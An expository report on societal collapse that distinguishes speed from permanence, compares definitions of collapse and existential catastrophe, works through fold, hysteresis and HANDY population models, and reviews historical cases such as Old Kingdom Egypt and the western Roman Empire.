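# Sudden, Gradual and Irreversible Collapse: What Makes a Catastrophe Final and How This Shapes Existential Risk Arguments

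## Speed and permanence as separate questions

Societal collapse is a large loss of a society's population, its institutions or its capacity to meet people's basic needs. Archaeologists and historians study it in past societies such as the western Roman Empire and the Maya cities of Central America. Ecologists, climate researchers and people who work on threats to humanity as a whole study it as something that could happen again. How fast a collapse happens and whether what it destroys ever comes back are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

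How quickly a society collapses does not determine whether it recovers. An atomic bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima on one morning in August 1945, but by 1960 more people lived in the city than before the war. Cumming and Peterson, in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse* (2017), a review of seventeen cases from history, ecology and economics, note archaeological evidence that the Norse settlement in Greenland declined and emptied towards the end of the fourteenth century. Some evidence suggests that the last few families starved. But the archaeologist Guy Middleton, whose interpretation the review reports, thinks people gradually left this harsh and isolated place until the settlement ended. If Middleton is right, Norse Greenland disappeared permanently without any single disaster.

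Here, a loss is "sharp" if it happens fast relative to a society's ability to respond, usually within one generation, and "final" if it leaves little or no chance of recovery. A loss can be both, only one, or neither.

| | Recoverable | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Hiroshima after 1945 | Pompeii after AD 79 |
| Gradual | Long falls in income in Uganda or Mozambique, 1960s–1990s | Norse Greenland, on Middleton's reading |

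Vesuvius buried Pompeii in about two days, and the place never again functioned as a Roman town. A study of eight low-income countries, which Cumming and Peterson include among their cases, provides an example of slow but reversible decline. Income per head in these countries fell for years, but according to the study, recovery can be quick once the causes are gone. Recovery was slower where a country had inherited high inflation and debt and could not pay for a stimulus.

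Two of these examples are single cities, which limits what they can show about a worldwide collapse. Hiroshima could rebuild with help from the rest of Japan, but a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected region to help. The grid also omits that finality comes in degrees (the philosopher Hilary Greaves treats permanence this way) and that one place can recover in some respects and not in others. Merrymeeting Bay in Maine, another of Cumming and Peterson's cases, lost most of its migratory fish to two centuries of dams, overfishing and pollution. It has been recovering gradually since 1972, but some parts of its ecosystem may never fully come back. Anyone making a claim about recovery therefore has to specify which capacity they mean. Hiroshima regained its population and its working institutions, but recovery in this sense does not undo the harm to the people who died.

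### What counts as a collapse

Much of the disagreement about how collapses unfold starts with the definition, because several standard definitions of collapse already specify how fast it happens or whether it is permanent.

Most later writers start from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse. In his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, which Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on 'Collapse'* (2021) excerpts, Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, lists the elements of this complexity as social ranks, specialised economic roles, central control by an elite, and regulation of behaviour, for instance by the rule of law. "Established" means that the society had held that level, or had been developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. "Rapid"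 means no more than a few decades. Tainter classes milder or slower losses as "weakness and decline".

So Tainter's definition of collapse requires speed but not permanence. A society that lost its ranks and offices in twenty years and rebuilt them a century later would still have collapsed. In *How Civilizations Fall*, John Michael Greer complains that many of Tainter's examples took longer than the definition allows, and that the theory neglects how breakdown unfolds over time.

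Jared Diamond, whose 2005 book *Collapse* brought the subject to a wide public, adds population to the definition. Cumming and Peterson quote him as defining collapse as a drastic decrease in human numbers "and/or" in political, economic or social complexity. A society can therefore qualify by losing either most of its people or its hierarchy, even if it keeps the other. Diamond sets no limit in years.

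Neither definition explains why anyone should want to prevent a collapse. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* (2024), illustrate this with the colonial empires, whose break-up in the mid-twentieth century was a clear loss of hierarchy and central control that most people would celebrate. They propose that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of the majority of its population, with water, food and security as the minimum. They compare this to a collapsed house, which no longer shelters anyone, is damaged in every room, and must be rebuilt from the ground up.

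*A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse* (Steel, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer academic definition of collapse, in which reduced collective capacity results in a "difficult to reverse" loss of basic functioning. It excludes many cases that other definitions would include, such as an empire that splits into working independent states, or a dictatorship that loses its central control but becomes a democracy with a better economy and less corruption. It also excludes the industrial revolution, although that changed the identity of whole societies.

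According to Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, both sides of the long dispute over the end of the classic Maya period agree that the class of divine kings had greatly diminished by then, but they disagree about whether to call that a collapse. Under the capacity definition, the dispute becomes one about evidence for whether the population shrank because people starved, fell ill and killed one another, or because they moved away in search of something better. The same test applies to the future. In 2023, Tuvalu, an island country in the Pacific, wrote into its constitution that losing its land to climate change would not end its existence as a state. If its people became stateless refugees without shelter or health care, Tuvalu would have collapsed. If other countries took them in as legal residents and continued to recognise their citizenship, Tuvalu would have lost its land but survived as a society.

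One drawback of this definition is that archaeologists can count abandoned settlements more easily than they can establish whether the people who left them were in need. But it connects the word "collapse" to harm. It also treats time in the opposite way to Tainter's definition, requiring a degree of permanence ("difficult to reverse") but no particular speed. Steel, Phillips and their co-authors leave out speed because they expect any collapse caused by climate change to be lengthy, and they cite other authors who hold that collapse is rarely fast.

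### Four criteria, and two cases that strain them

Cumming and Peterson want both speed and permanence in the definition, with numbers attached. They set four conditions.

1. The system must lose its identity, meaning the key people, components and relationships that make it the same system over time.
2. It must lose them fast relative to the time those components take to renew themselves. For human societies this typically means under 25 years, about one generation. For a redwood forest it might mean a century.
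3. The loss must be substantial.
4. The consequences must last longer than a generation, or much longer than the system's usual ups and downs.

Identity is the most useful concept here. Cumming and Peterson point out that people who argue about the fall of Rome assume, without saying so, that the western empire is what fell, although the eastern one continued. An observer chooses what counts as identity, so the choice is subjective, but Cumming and Peterson deny that it is arbitrary as long as people state it and agree on it. For example, a researcher might say that a landscape is no longer forested when forest covers less than 45% of it, because around that point a randomly cleared landscape becomes more disconnected than connected.

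Conditions 2 and 4 together narrow the grid to sharp falls with lasting effects. Gradual losses count as "decline", and a quick recovery disqualifies a case. By this standard Hiroshima did not collapse, because its population recovered within fifteen years. Sharp, lasting falls may be well worth studying, but cases chosen this way can't show how often collapses have lasting effects, because the selection guarantees that they all do.

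Their examples do not fit the time limit well either. To show what "substantial" might mean, Cumming and Peterson cite Detroit, which went from about 2 million people in 1950 to about 700,000 in 2013, and the lowland Maya of Guatemala, whose population fell by over 90% between roughly AD 790 and 890 (the figure is Diamond's, and other scholars dispute both the timing and the causes). At a steady proportional rate, Detroit lost about a third of its people every 25 years and the Maya somewhat over two fifths. Neither society lost most of its people within a generation, let alone the 80% that Cumming and Peterson offer as an example threshold.

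One defence of the 25-year figure is that it applies to the loss of identity, which might happen quickly in the middle of a much longer decline. A Maya city could lose its king, and with him its political order, in a few years, while its population fell over a century. This defence seems plausible for the Maya but is harder to make for Detroit. It also doesn't help much with the wider set of cases, where the evidence on the western Roman Empire runs from about AD 200 to 476 and that on Easter Island from about 1300 to 1600. Some cases do come close to 25 years, such as early farming populations in south-west Asia, Mesopotamia and Peru, which appear to have collapsed in under 30 years.

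The simplest solution is to leave speed and permanence out of the definition of "collapse" and state them separately each time, as this report does from here on. Detroit and the lowland Maya then both count as gradual collapses, though of very different depth, and whether either was final is a separate question. Explaining why some systems fall suddenly, and why some do not recover when conditions improve, requires the concepts of tipping points and hysteresis.

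### Permanent, at any speed

Writers on threats to humanity as a whole made the opposite choice to Tainter's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, which collects the main definitions, quotes his definition as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2012 he changed this to premature extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for *desirable* future development. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

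All of these definitions require permanence, and none mentions speed. They are also much harder to meet than the definitions of collapse. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A war that killed a billion people and left the survivors to rebuild over two centuries would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

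Ord's use of "permanent" allows for "some remote chance of recovery." He deliberately leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone. Convergence Analysis would specify "the vast majority" of that potential in the definition, so that nobody reads it as requiring complete destruction.

When harm arrives long after its cause, Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, so an existential catastrophe could happen some time before it looked like one. His main worry about climate change is that people alive now might make a future disaster almost inevitable. In that case, the catastrophe would happen this century, even if its worst effects came much later.

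An existential catastrophe might never look like a catastrophe. Ord allows that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then merely freezing that state in place would count, for example through an irrevocable decision to give up further technology. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate a child, which causes no immediate suffering but may be a lifelong loss. The comparison depends on how much better one thinks humanity's future could be. Ord deliberately leaves open exactly how the possible futures determine "potential", and according to Convergence Analysis, Bostrom does not spell out the term either, so people who agree on every fact about a frozen world could still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

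The usual word for such freezing is lock-in, a state that sustains itself so well that later people can hardly change it. Climate researchers use the word in a much weaker sense. *Annex I*, the glossary to the latest synthesis report from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, applies the term to any situation in which past developments determine or constrain a system's future. A city laid out around motorways would qualify, even though its residents could rebuild it.

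### "Abrupt" and "irreversible" in climate science

The IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary to its assessment of the physical science, defines an abrupt change in a system as one "substantially faster than the typical rate of the changes in its history". Because the comparison is with the system's own past, a change in an ocean current can take decades and still be abrupt. The glossary defines "abrupt climate change" more narrowly, as change that is large in scale, takes place over a few decades or less, has substantial impacts, and persists, or is likely to persist, for at least a few decades. Like Cumming and Peterson, the IPCC includes some permanence in a term that seems to describe only speed.

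Irreversibility is also relative to a time scale. A disturbed state is irreversible *on a given time scale* if natural recovery would take substantially longer than that. A state that needs 500 years to recover is irreversible for someone planning the next fifty years, but reversible for someone thinking about the next hundred thousand. The same glossary describes one kind of glacier retreat as irreversible "on the decadal to centennial time scale". A change that is irreversible in this sense may be far from permanent in Ord's sense.

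The definition also counts only recovery through natural processes. That makes sense for ice and oceans, but societies recover because people rebuild them, and people may sometimes repair a natural system faster than it would recover on its own. In an IPCC report, "irreversible" describes the physical system over a stated period. Showing that the people who live in it would suffer a final loss takes a further argument.

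### Putting the two together

A short formula keeps the pieces apart. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use it for catastrophes that involve AI, but nothing in it depends on the cause. Let $C$ be a specified catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, within a specified period, and let $E$ be an existential outcome. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(E \text{ and not } C).$$

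The first term is the chance of the catastrophe times the chance that it proves final. The second is the chance of reaching a final outcome without such a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as final: human extinction, a permanent loss of the capacity for a viable civilisation, and a permanent loss of people's say over their own future. Dropping the second term would mean assuming it is zero. They keep it because the last of these outcomes could come about through many small transfers of authority, without any disaster.

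Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening this century, that 5% of such catastrophes would be final, and that there is a 1% chance of a final outcome without a catastrophe. The total chance of a final outcome is then 0.5% plus 1%, or 1.5%. Most of this risk comes from outcomes that become final without a catastrophe, so doubling the chance that a catastrophe proves final raises the total only to 2%.

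Sienicki and Sienicki correctly call the formula for the catastrophe branch an accounting identity, not an estimate. It follows from the rules of probability and holds for any probabilities entered into it, but those probabilities must come from elsewhere. The formula also does not assume that the causes of a catastrophe are independent of the causes of a failed recovery. This matters because the same power grids and governments may affect both.

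They also warn against reading the middle factor, $P(E \mid C)$, on its own. The 10% chance of catastrophe in the example might consist of 9.5 percentage points of recoverable catastrophes and 0.5 points of final ones. A policy that prevents half of the recoverable catastrophes and a fifth of the final ones would lower the chance of catastrophe to 5.15%, of which 0.4 points are final. The chance that a catastrophe proves final would then rise from 5% to nearly 8%. Someone who watched only that figure would think the policy had done harm, although it made both kinds of catastrophe less likely.

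Speed has no symbol of its own here, but it can enter through the definition of $C$. If $C$ means a sudden disaster, every gradual route to a final outcome belongs in the second term. Speed can also change the values of the other terms. For instance, a slow decline might give people time to stop it, or a fast one might destroy what they would need to rebuild. Such claims are empirical, and each needs its own evidence.

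Permanence raises a different difficulty because nobody can observe it directly. A society's failure to recover within a hundred years does not show that it never will. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a researcher who measures failure to recover by some date should report exactly that, and that a claim of irreversible loss needs an explanation of why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed.

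## Why some falls are sudden and some do not reverse

Most proposed causes of a society's collapse had struck that society before without destroying it. Earthquakes wrecked the palaces of Minoan Crete several times, and the Minoans rebuilt them more splendidly. Rome held off its neighbours for centuries before they overran it. Roman concludes that no single cause can explain why a society breaks down when it does, and that an explanation has to include feedbacks, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. Even a very simple feedback can explain why a society survives the same kind of shock several times before collapsing, and why it might not recover after the shock has passed.

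### One threshold on the way down, another on the way up

Let $x$ stand for the state of a society and $a$ for the conditions that support it, such as rainfall, soil or trade. Suppose that $x$ changes over time according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a + x - x^3.$$

A positive $x$ means that institutions work and people can meet their needs, and a negative $x$ means that the society has collapsed. The middle term is the feedback. A working society strengthens itself (taxes pay for irrigation, which raises harvests and therefore tax revenue), while a collapsed one deteriorates further. The cubic term stops either process from continuing forever. The numbers have no units and do not describe any actual society.

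The society is at rest when $dx/dt$ is zero. With $a = 0$, this happens at $x = 1$, $x = 0$ and $x = -1$. The two outer values are stable, so $x$ returns to them after a small push. The middle value is a threshold, and a small push in either direction makes $x$ move further away from it.

| Conditions $a$ | Working state | Threshold | Collapsed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | none | none |
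| 0.3 | 1.13 | −0.34 | −0.79 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | −1.13 |
| −0.5 | none | none | −1.19 |

Now let $a$ fall slowly from zero. At first $x$ only slides, from 1 to about 0.58. When $a$ reaches about −0.385, the working state and the threshold meet and vanish, and $x$ drops to −1.15, the only resting place left. Mathematicians call this a fold. (The slope of the right-hand side, $1 - 3x^2$, is zero at $x = \pm 1/\sqrt{3}$, which gives the critical conditions $a = \pm\sqrt{4/27}$. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) uses the same equation and the same limits.)

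Raising $a$ back to −0.38 does not undo the fall, because the collapsed state exists until $a$ reaches +0.385, when $x$ jumps back up. This gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis. If the survivors can repair conditions only as far as $a = 0.3$, $x$ stays near −0.79, although a society that had never fallen would be doing well at 1.13 under the same conditions. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) describes a social example of such a feedback, the poverty trap, in which low income, poor education or disease keeps people poor despite development efforts.

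The drop itself also takes time. If $a$ stops at −0.40, just past the threshold, $x$ takes about 7 units of time to fall from 0.58 to 0.40 but only about 4 more to reach −0.9. *Rate and memory effects in bifurcation-induced tipping* (2023) calls the interval after the threshold "borrowed time", because people can still prevent the fall by reversing the change in conditions. In this equation, a rescue that starts at state $x$ has to raise $a$ above $x^3 - x$. Delay makes the rescue harder long before it makes it impossible, because the level $a$ must exceed rises from about −0.34 at $x = 0.40$ to zero at $x = 0$ and 0.375 at $x = -0.5$.

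In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) start by defining a tipping point broadly, as a state in which a small change in conditions can lead to a large change in the system. Many definitions add that the change must be abrupt and irreversible, and the fold is one of several mathematical structures that can produce such behaviour. Evidence that a society is near a tipping point in the broad sense is therefore not enough to show that its collapse would be sudden or irreversible.

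### Fast and slow routes to the same end

A sudden shock can strike while conditions stay the same. Suppose that a war or an epidemic knocks $x$ from 1 down to 0.1 while $a$ stays at 0. This is a severe collapse, but $x$ is still above the threshold and climbs back towards 1. If the shock takes $x$ to −0.1 instead, $x$ sinks to −1 and stays there. The two shocks are equally sudden and almost equally large, but only the second causes an irreversible collapse.

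The same example explains the Minoan puzzle. At $a = 0$ a shock has to push $x$ down by more than 1 to cross the threshold. At $a = -0.3$ a shock of 0.45 is enough, because the working state has fallen to 0.79 and the threshold has risen to 0.34. A society whose soil or finances have worsened for a century may look much as it did before, and then collapse after an earthquake no stronger than one its ancestors survived. On this account, the slow decline made the collapse possible and the earthquake determined when it happened.

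A loss can be final without a shock or a threshold. Suppose a society uses up 1% of what remains of a non-renewable stock each year. After 300 years it has $0.99^{300}$ of the stock left, or about 5%. Nothing dramatic happens in any year, but the stock never comes back. The society can regain what the stock made possible only if it finds a substitute.

Sometimes the speed of a change does decide the outcome. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change so fast that a system fails to keep up with its own resting state, although it would have survived the same total change at a slower pace. This cannot happen in the equation above as long as $a$ stays between −0.385 and +0.385 and $x$ starts at the working state, because that state never lies below 0.58 and the threshold never lies above it. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) adds a "tilt" to equations of this family,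 which makes the resting state itself shift as conditions change, so speed can matter. A fast change is therefore more dangerous than a slow one when a society has to move to a new way of living and needs time to get there, but this isn't true of every threat.

### A model with people and nature in it

The feedback in the fold equation is an assumption. In *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014) tried instead to derive collapse from how people use resources. They started from biologists' predator-prey equations, with people as the predator and nature as the prey, and tracked four quantities: commoners $x_C$, elites $x_E$, nature $y$ and stored wealth $w$.

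$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{dx_C}{dt} &= \beta_C x_C - \alpha_C x_C\\
\frac{dx_E}{dt} &= \beta_E x_E - \alpha_E x_E\\
\frac{dy}{dt} &= \gamma y(\lambda - y) - \delta x_C y\\
\frac{dw}{dt} &= \delta x_C y - C_C - C_E
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines are births minus deaths. In the third, nature regrows towards a maximum $\lambda$, fastest when it is at half that level, and loses whatever the commoners extract. The depletion factor $\delta$ measures how much each commoner takes. The extracted amount enters the store of wealth, from which commoners consume $C_C$ and elites $C_E$. Elites extract nothing, and each consumes $\kappa$ times as much as a commoner while wealth lasts. With the typical values, the birth rate is 3% a year and the death rate is 1%, rising to 7% when the store runs out. A well-fed population grows by 2% a year, while a starving one shrinks by about 4%, which halves it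 roughly every 17 years.

Wolves begin to starve when rabbits become scarce, but people can live on stored food. While their granaries are full, they keep having children even as nature declines, so their numbers can grow far beyond what the land will support.

**Loss of labour.** Motesharrei and colleagues call the first kind of collapse Type-L. Suppose that $\kappa$ is 100 and that food runs short. The commoner population stops growing when rations fall to two thirds of the full amount. Elites still have far more than they need and keep growing by 2% a year, so no level of wealth keeps both populations steady. The elites' share of the store grows until the commoners starve, production falls, and the elites starve after them. The quantities are abstract, and the run that shows this starts with 100 commoners and a thousandth of one elite person. For about 500 years the society looks just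 like a sustainable one. After its wealth peaks, it takes more than 400 years to disappear, and nature then grows back to its maximum because nobody is left to use it.

In this version of HANDY, the last few commoners do not start again on the recovered land because the elites' numbers never shrink proportionally faster than the commoners', so the burden on each worker never gets lighter. The model also has no outside population that could supply new workers.

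Type-N collapse, in which a society exhausts nature, can happen without inequality. In a society without elites, the population settles smoothly at the highest number the land can support if the depletion factor is at a certain level. If each worker takes 2.5 times as much, the population overshoots, oscillates and settles at 64% of that number, because nature is left at a lower level and regrows more slowly. At 4 times, the society repeatedly booms and collapses almost completely. At 5.5 times, people, wealth and nature all fall to zero and do not recover.

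The last two outcomes differ because both terms in the equation for nature contain $y$. If a little nature survives the crash, it regrows quickly once most of the people have died, and a new cycle starts. If $y$ is exactly zero, both terms stay zero and nature cannot regrow.

But nature never reaches zero in the exact equation, because extraction removes a proportion of whatever is left. Motesharrei and colleagues computed their runs in one-year steps. At the highest depletion factor, a population above about 54,500 (the land supports at most 75,000, at the best depletion factor) would take more from a nearly exhausted nature in one step than the stock and its regrowth combined. Patry, Morel and colleagues (2024) report in *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations* that the computed stock of nature, $y$, can turn negative, and that they set it to zero when it does.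 They defend the result as realistic because a fully collapsed nature would take a very long time to thrive again.

That defence seems reasonable for a fishery with too few fish left to breed, but it means that the finality of a Type-N collapse comes from an assumption about the last remnant of nature. Motesharrei and colleagues count it as a strength of HANDY that it produces irreversible collapse without a built-in level below which nature cannot regrow, and they attribute this to the accumulation of wealth. Accumulated wealth explains the huge overshoot, but not why the last remnant of nature disappears.

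### What later versions changed

Tonnelier (2023), in *Sustainability or societal collapse, dynamics and bifurcations of the handy model*, used bifurcation analysis to work out how the model's long-run outcome depends on the depletion rate and the inequality factor. Some collapses in the model are irreversible. For some parameter values, a sustainable equilibrium and endless cycles of prosperity and collapse are both possible, so two societies with identical parameters can have different futures if they start from different conditions. This resembles the two shocks at $a = 0$, except that here the bad outcome includes repeated recoveries.

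Patry and colleagues added random good and bad years to the society without elites and ran each case 1,000 times. Disturbances of about 3% of the population barely changed the averages at the two lower depletion factors. At the highest factor, where the society had gone straight to full collapse, two further oscillations appeared and some runs escaped collapse. A few lucky years can therefore make the difference between a final collapse and a reversible Type-N collapse.

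The original HANDY model did not separate renewable resources, such as forests, from non-renewable ones, such as coal. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) gives non-renewable resources their own equation and merges the two social classes into one population. In this model, if people consume more than renewable resources can provide, the population dies out however large the non-renewable stock was. A large stock only raises the peak and delays extinction, and the society can look stable before then. Using the stock faster makes the fall more abrupt, while consuming only slightly more than the renewable limit leads to a long, slow decline that still ends in extinction.

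They also tested late rescues. In one run that was heading for collapse, a large cut in extraction allowed nature to recover, but the population still died out because it went on consuming too much. Cutting extraction and consumption at the same time saved the population. The same measures would have failed if they had come slightly later. When the rescue worked, the survivors could later return to their old habits without a second collapse because there were fewer of them by then.

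In one comparison, nature's capacity to regrow fell as the population grew. People survived if that capacity recovered when the population fell, even after a delay, but died out if it stayed at its lowest point. In a society that extracted and consumed less, permanent damage led to extinction only when it was severe, so permanent damage to nature does not always mean the permanent loss of a society.

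Savitsky, Burnett and Beckage (2025), in *Carbon, Climate, and Collapse*, joined HANDY to a simple climate model. In the combined model, wealth causes emissions, which cause warming. Warming reduces both the carbon that vegetation absorbs and the maximum level to which nature can regrow. They removed inequality in consumption and ran the model for 1,000 years from 1850 with each of 648 combinations of parameters. In every run with emissions above zero, the population peaked around 2100 and fell below one person between 2394 and 2850. Only populations with no emissions reached an equilibrium.

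The dates are for extinction, so a collapse in the ordinary sense would come earlier. Ecosystems that tolerated more warming delayed extinction, but they also allowed people to emit more before then, so the final warming was greater. Savitsky and colleagues call this a paradox of resilience and worry that people would mistake the delay for sustainability.

Their finding that all runs collapse is much less surprising than it sounds, because each society emits the same amount of carbon per unit of wealth for a thousand years and never invents cleaner technology or changes policy in response to the damage. Savitsky and colleagues acknowledge these omissions, but argue that a gradual fall in carbon intensity would only postpone collapse unless net emissions reached zero. This is probably the most useful lesson of the exercise, because it concerns the level that emissions eventually reach rather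 than when the population disappears.

### Four features that make a collapse final

These models close off recovery in different ways, and each way points to something one could look for in a real or imagined catastrophe.

1. *Those who could rebuild are gone.* In a Type-L collapse nature recovers fully and it makes no difference. Extinction is the complete form, but a society can also lose the particular people who knew how to run its irrigation or its power stations, in which case recovery depends on whether others can relearn the work.
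2. *The means of rebuilding are gone.* This is Type-N collapse, or the shrinking stock that never refills. It includes the loss of soil, seed and tools, and possibly of easily reached fuel.
3. *The new state maintains itself.* People and resources both survive, but the feedbacks now work against recovery, as they do at $a = 0.3$ in the fold equation. Poverty traps are a modest case, and a regime that used AI to make itself irremovable would be an extreme one.
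4. *No unaffected region can help.* Every model so far describes a single society with no outside. Motesharrei and colleagues left linked regions to later work.

Linking two societies in the fold equation shows why the fourth feature matters. Suppose the society stuck at −0.79 with $a = 0.3$ has a neighbour under the same conditions, and each one's equation gains a tenth of the other's state. If the neighbour is still working, the link raises the collapsed society's effective conditions to about 0.41, which is above 0.385, so the society recovers. If both have collapsed, the link lowers each one's state further, to about −0.87, and neither recovers. A link that lets one society recover from a local disaster can therefore keep both collapsed after a general one. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) studies how sudden shifts also spread along such links.

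In an isolated society, any one of the first three features can be enough to make a collapse final. Elsewhere, people can move in, ships can bring seed and fuel, and foreign money or armies can break a trap. So whether a local collapse is final usually depends on the fourth feature, the lack of outside help. Only the extinction of all humans is final without further argument. The other features come in degrees, so anyone who claims that a loss is final has to say how complete they are.

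### The objection that nobody has measured the parameters

A sceptic can fairly object that these results come from mathematical models of imaginary societies. Motesharrei and colleagues offer HANDY as a framework for "thought experiments" and do not intend it to describe individual cases. They had to invent a unit, the eco-dollar, to measure nature and wealth on one scale. Patry and colleagues limit their model to societies between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Savitsky and colleagues did not calibrate theirs to any particular dataset, and say that projections would need more complete models.

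More complete models require more measurements. World3, the model behind the widely read 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, has hundreds of variables and thousands of parameters. Badoual and colleagues doubt that anyone could measure all of these well enough for a long-term prediction. The model's supporters reply that most runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions. But this agreement is weak evidence if the runs share a mistake in the model's structure.

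The historical matches are also weak. Motesharrei and colleagues compare Type-L collapse to the Maya, reversible Type-N collapse to Greece and Rome, and irreversible Type-N collapse to Easter Island. But according to Badoual and colleagues, research in the past few years has refuted the claim that Easter Island's population fell massively. And a model that can produce smooth growth, cycles, slow decline and extinction will resemble almost any history if its parameters are chosen to fit.

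So we cannot use these models to estimate how likely a modern society is to collapse, or how likely a collapse is to be final. We can use them to show that some arguments are invalid, even without measurements. A sudden fall does not imply that a society will never recover, since the model recovers after the shock from 1 to 0.1. Because of hysteresis, a society can also stay collapsed after conditions return to normal.

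Some results also hold for a whole class of equations. Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, replaced HANDY's formulas with a few general conditions. The main ones are that the elites' growth rate is never below the commoners', that elites are still increasing when commoners have just stopped, and that elites depend entirely on food that commoners gather. They proved that under these conditions both populations must die out, whatever the exact parameters. This answers part of the sceptic's complaint, since one can check such conditions without knowing nine numbers, but the conditions themselves can still be disputed. A society whose rich had far fewer children than its poor could break the first one, and in HANDY itself an unequal society settles without collapsing when elites have a lower birth rate and inequality is moderate. Akhavan and Yorke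 add that their result might not apply where people can plan their population size and use of resources.

Thresholds are hard to observe in real life, and *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* notes that some researchers consider the concept useless outside theory for this reason. Researchers have located some thresholds, with varying certainty, mostly in physical systems such as ice sheets. In societies, one sign of hysteresis would be a place where rain, soil and trade have returned to the level that once supported a large population, but the people have not returned. Such a place would fit the lower branch of the fold, but it would equally fit a population that had moved somewhere better and had no reason to come back, so it would not be enough to establish hysteresis.

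## The view that collapse is usually gradual and recoverable

Many archaeologists think that most famous collapses left plenty of survivors, who either moved away or stayed and lived under new rulers. On this view, the end of a civilisation was usually a long reorganisation, which looks sudden to us because it happened so long ago. Kings and monuments disappeared, but people continued to farm, speak their language and worship their gods.

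Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee made this case in *Questioning Collapse*, a book of essays replying to Diamond. Middleton (2012), in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, reports their conclusion that a social order and the people living under it seldom perish together. Middleton's own argument distinguishes states, which often collapse, from the cultural traditions around them, which mostly survive. Chinese, Greek, Egyptian, Maya and Mesopotamian states all broke down without those civilisations disappearing. Archaeologists recognise a "dark age" by its lack of texts, large sites and fine pottery, which belonged largely to the elite. Middleton reports Tainter's remark that life in such ages may have been little different for most people.

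Haldon, Chase and colleagues, in *Demystifying Collapse* (2020), explain why collapses in the distant past look more sudden than they were. The Ottoman and Spanish empires lost their power over two to three centuries, partly because of the cold and unstable climate of the Little Ice Age. Historians seldom call this a collapse, because detailed records let them follow each step. Without those records, the same decline might look like a rapid fall caused by climate. Haldon and colleagues agree with the geographer Karl Butzer, whom they cite, that the levels of a society need not fail together or at the same rate.

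This view depends partly on how collapse is defined. Haldon and colleagues, adapting Cumming and Peterson's four conditions, count a loss as collapse only if it happens within years or decades and has irreversible consequences. They would call anything slower a transformation. Few historical cases pass this test, but that doesn't show that societies usually recover what they lose. Middleton similarly complains that McAnany and Yoffee's book seems to suggest that collapse almost never happens, although political collapse is common. It is more useful to ask what each society lost and how long it took to get it back.

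### Four famous falls

| Case | What fell | What lasted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Kingdom Egypt, about 2200 BC | Rule by a single king, pyramid building | Farming, religion, local courts, foreign trade | One king again after about 150 years |
| Western Roman Empire, 5th century AD | Imperial government and its army | Christianity, Latin in many regions, the eastern empire | Western provinces never reunited |
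| Lowland Maya, about 800–900 | Divine kings, great inland cities | Coastal towns, farming, Mayan languages | Much of the interior stayed thinly settled into modern times |
| Eastern Mediterranean, about 1200 BC | Greek palaces, Hittite empire, some trading cities | Greek language, Egypt, Phoenician ports | Writing in Greece after about 400 years |

Egypt is the best case for the gradual view. Nineteenth-century scholars read ancient texts about famine and anarchy as records of a sudden disaster. Science's *Collapse?*, a report on a 2010 conference in Cambridge, describes how Egyptologists have revised this account. According to Miroslav Bárta, the kings were already building smaller pyramids by the 25th century BC, princesses were marrying outside the royal family, and power was moving to the regions. Desert beetles in a tomb from about 2300 BC suggest that the climate was drying well before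 the supposed great drought. After the Old Kingdom fell, Egyptians still imported copper, and local rulers adopted the idea of kingship. Haldon and colleagues add that these rulers had enough resources to feed their own armies. Bárta thinks peasants may not have noticed the change, but this is hard to check because they left almost no records.

The Egyptologist John Baines calls the gradual account "more or less a consensus", but the archaeologist Harvey Weiss still defends a rapid collapse caused by drought. The dispute matters beyond Egypt because in 2018 the body that names geological periods announced that its newest one had begun with droughts that brought down civilisations from Egypt to the Yangtze. Haldon and colleagues reply that there is no real evidence of mass mortality in the regions they examined. The kings of Ur reunited Mesopotamia while the drought was supposedly still under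 way. At Kültepe, a trading town in what is now Turkey, conditions turned dry around 2200 BC, but the town showed no signs of shrinking until about 1970 BC, and its last inhabitants left around 1700 BC.

For Rome, the written evidence is much better. Visigoths sacked the city in 410, and a general deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476. Haldon and colleagues accept that there were massacres and ruined harvests, but the violence never affected more than a handful of towns at a time. Most people went on with their lives, and by the later fifth century most had never known a functioning empire. They saw the old world continuing under new rulers. The elite authors who described the sack as the end of everything were a tiny, unrepresentative group. The loss was still large, even if most people did not notice it. The western provinces never again shared one government, and the city of Rome, which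 probably had around a million inhabitants at its height, did not have that many again until the 1930s.

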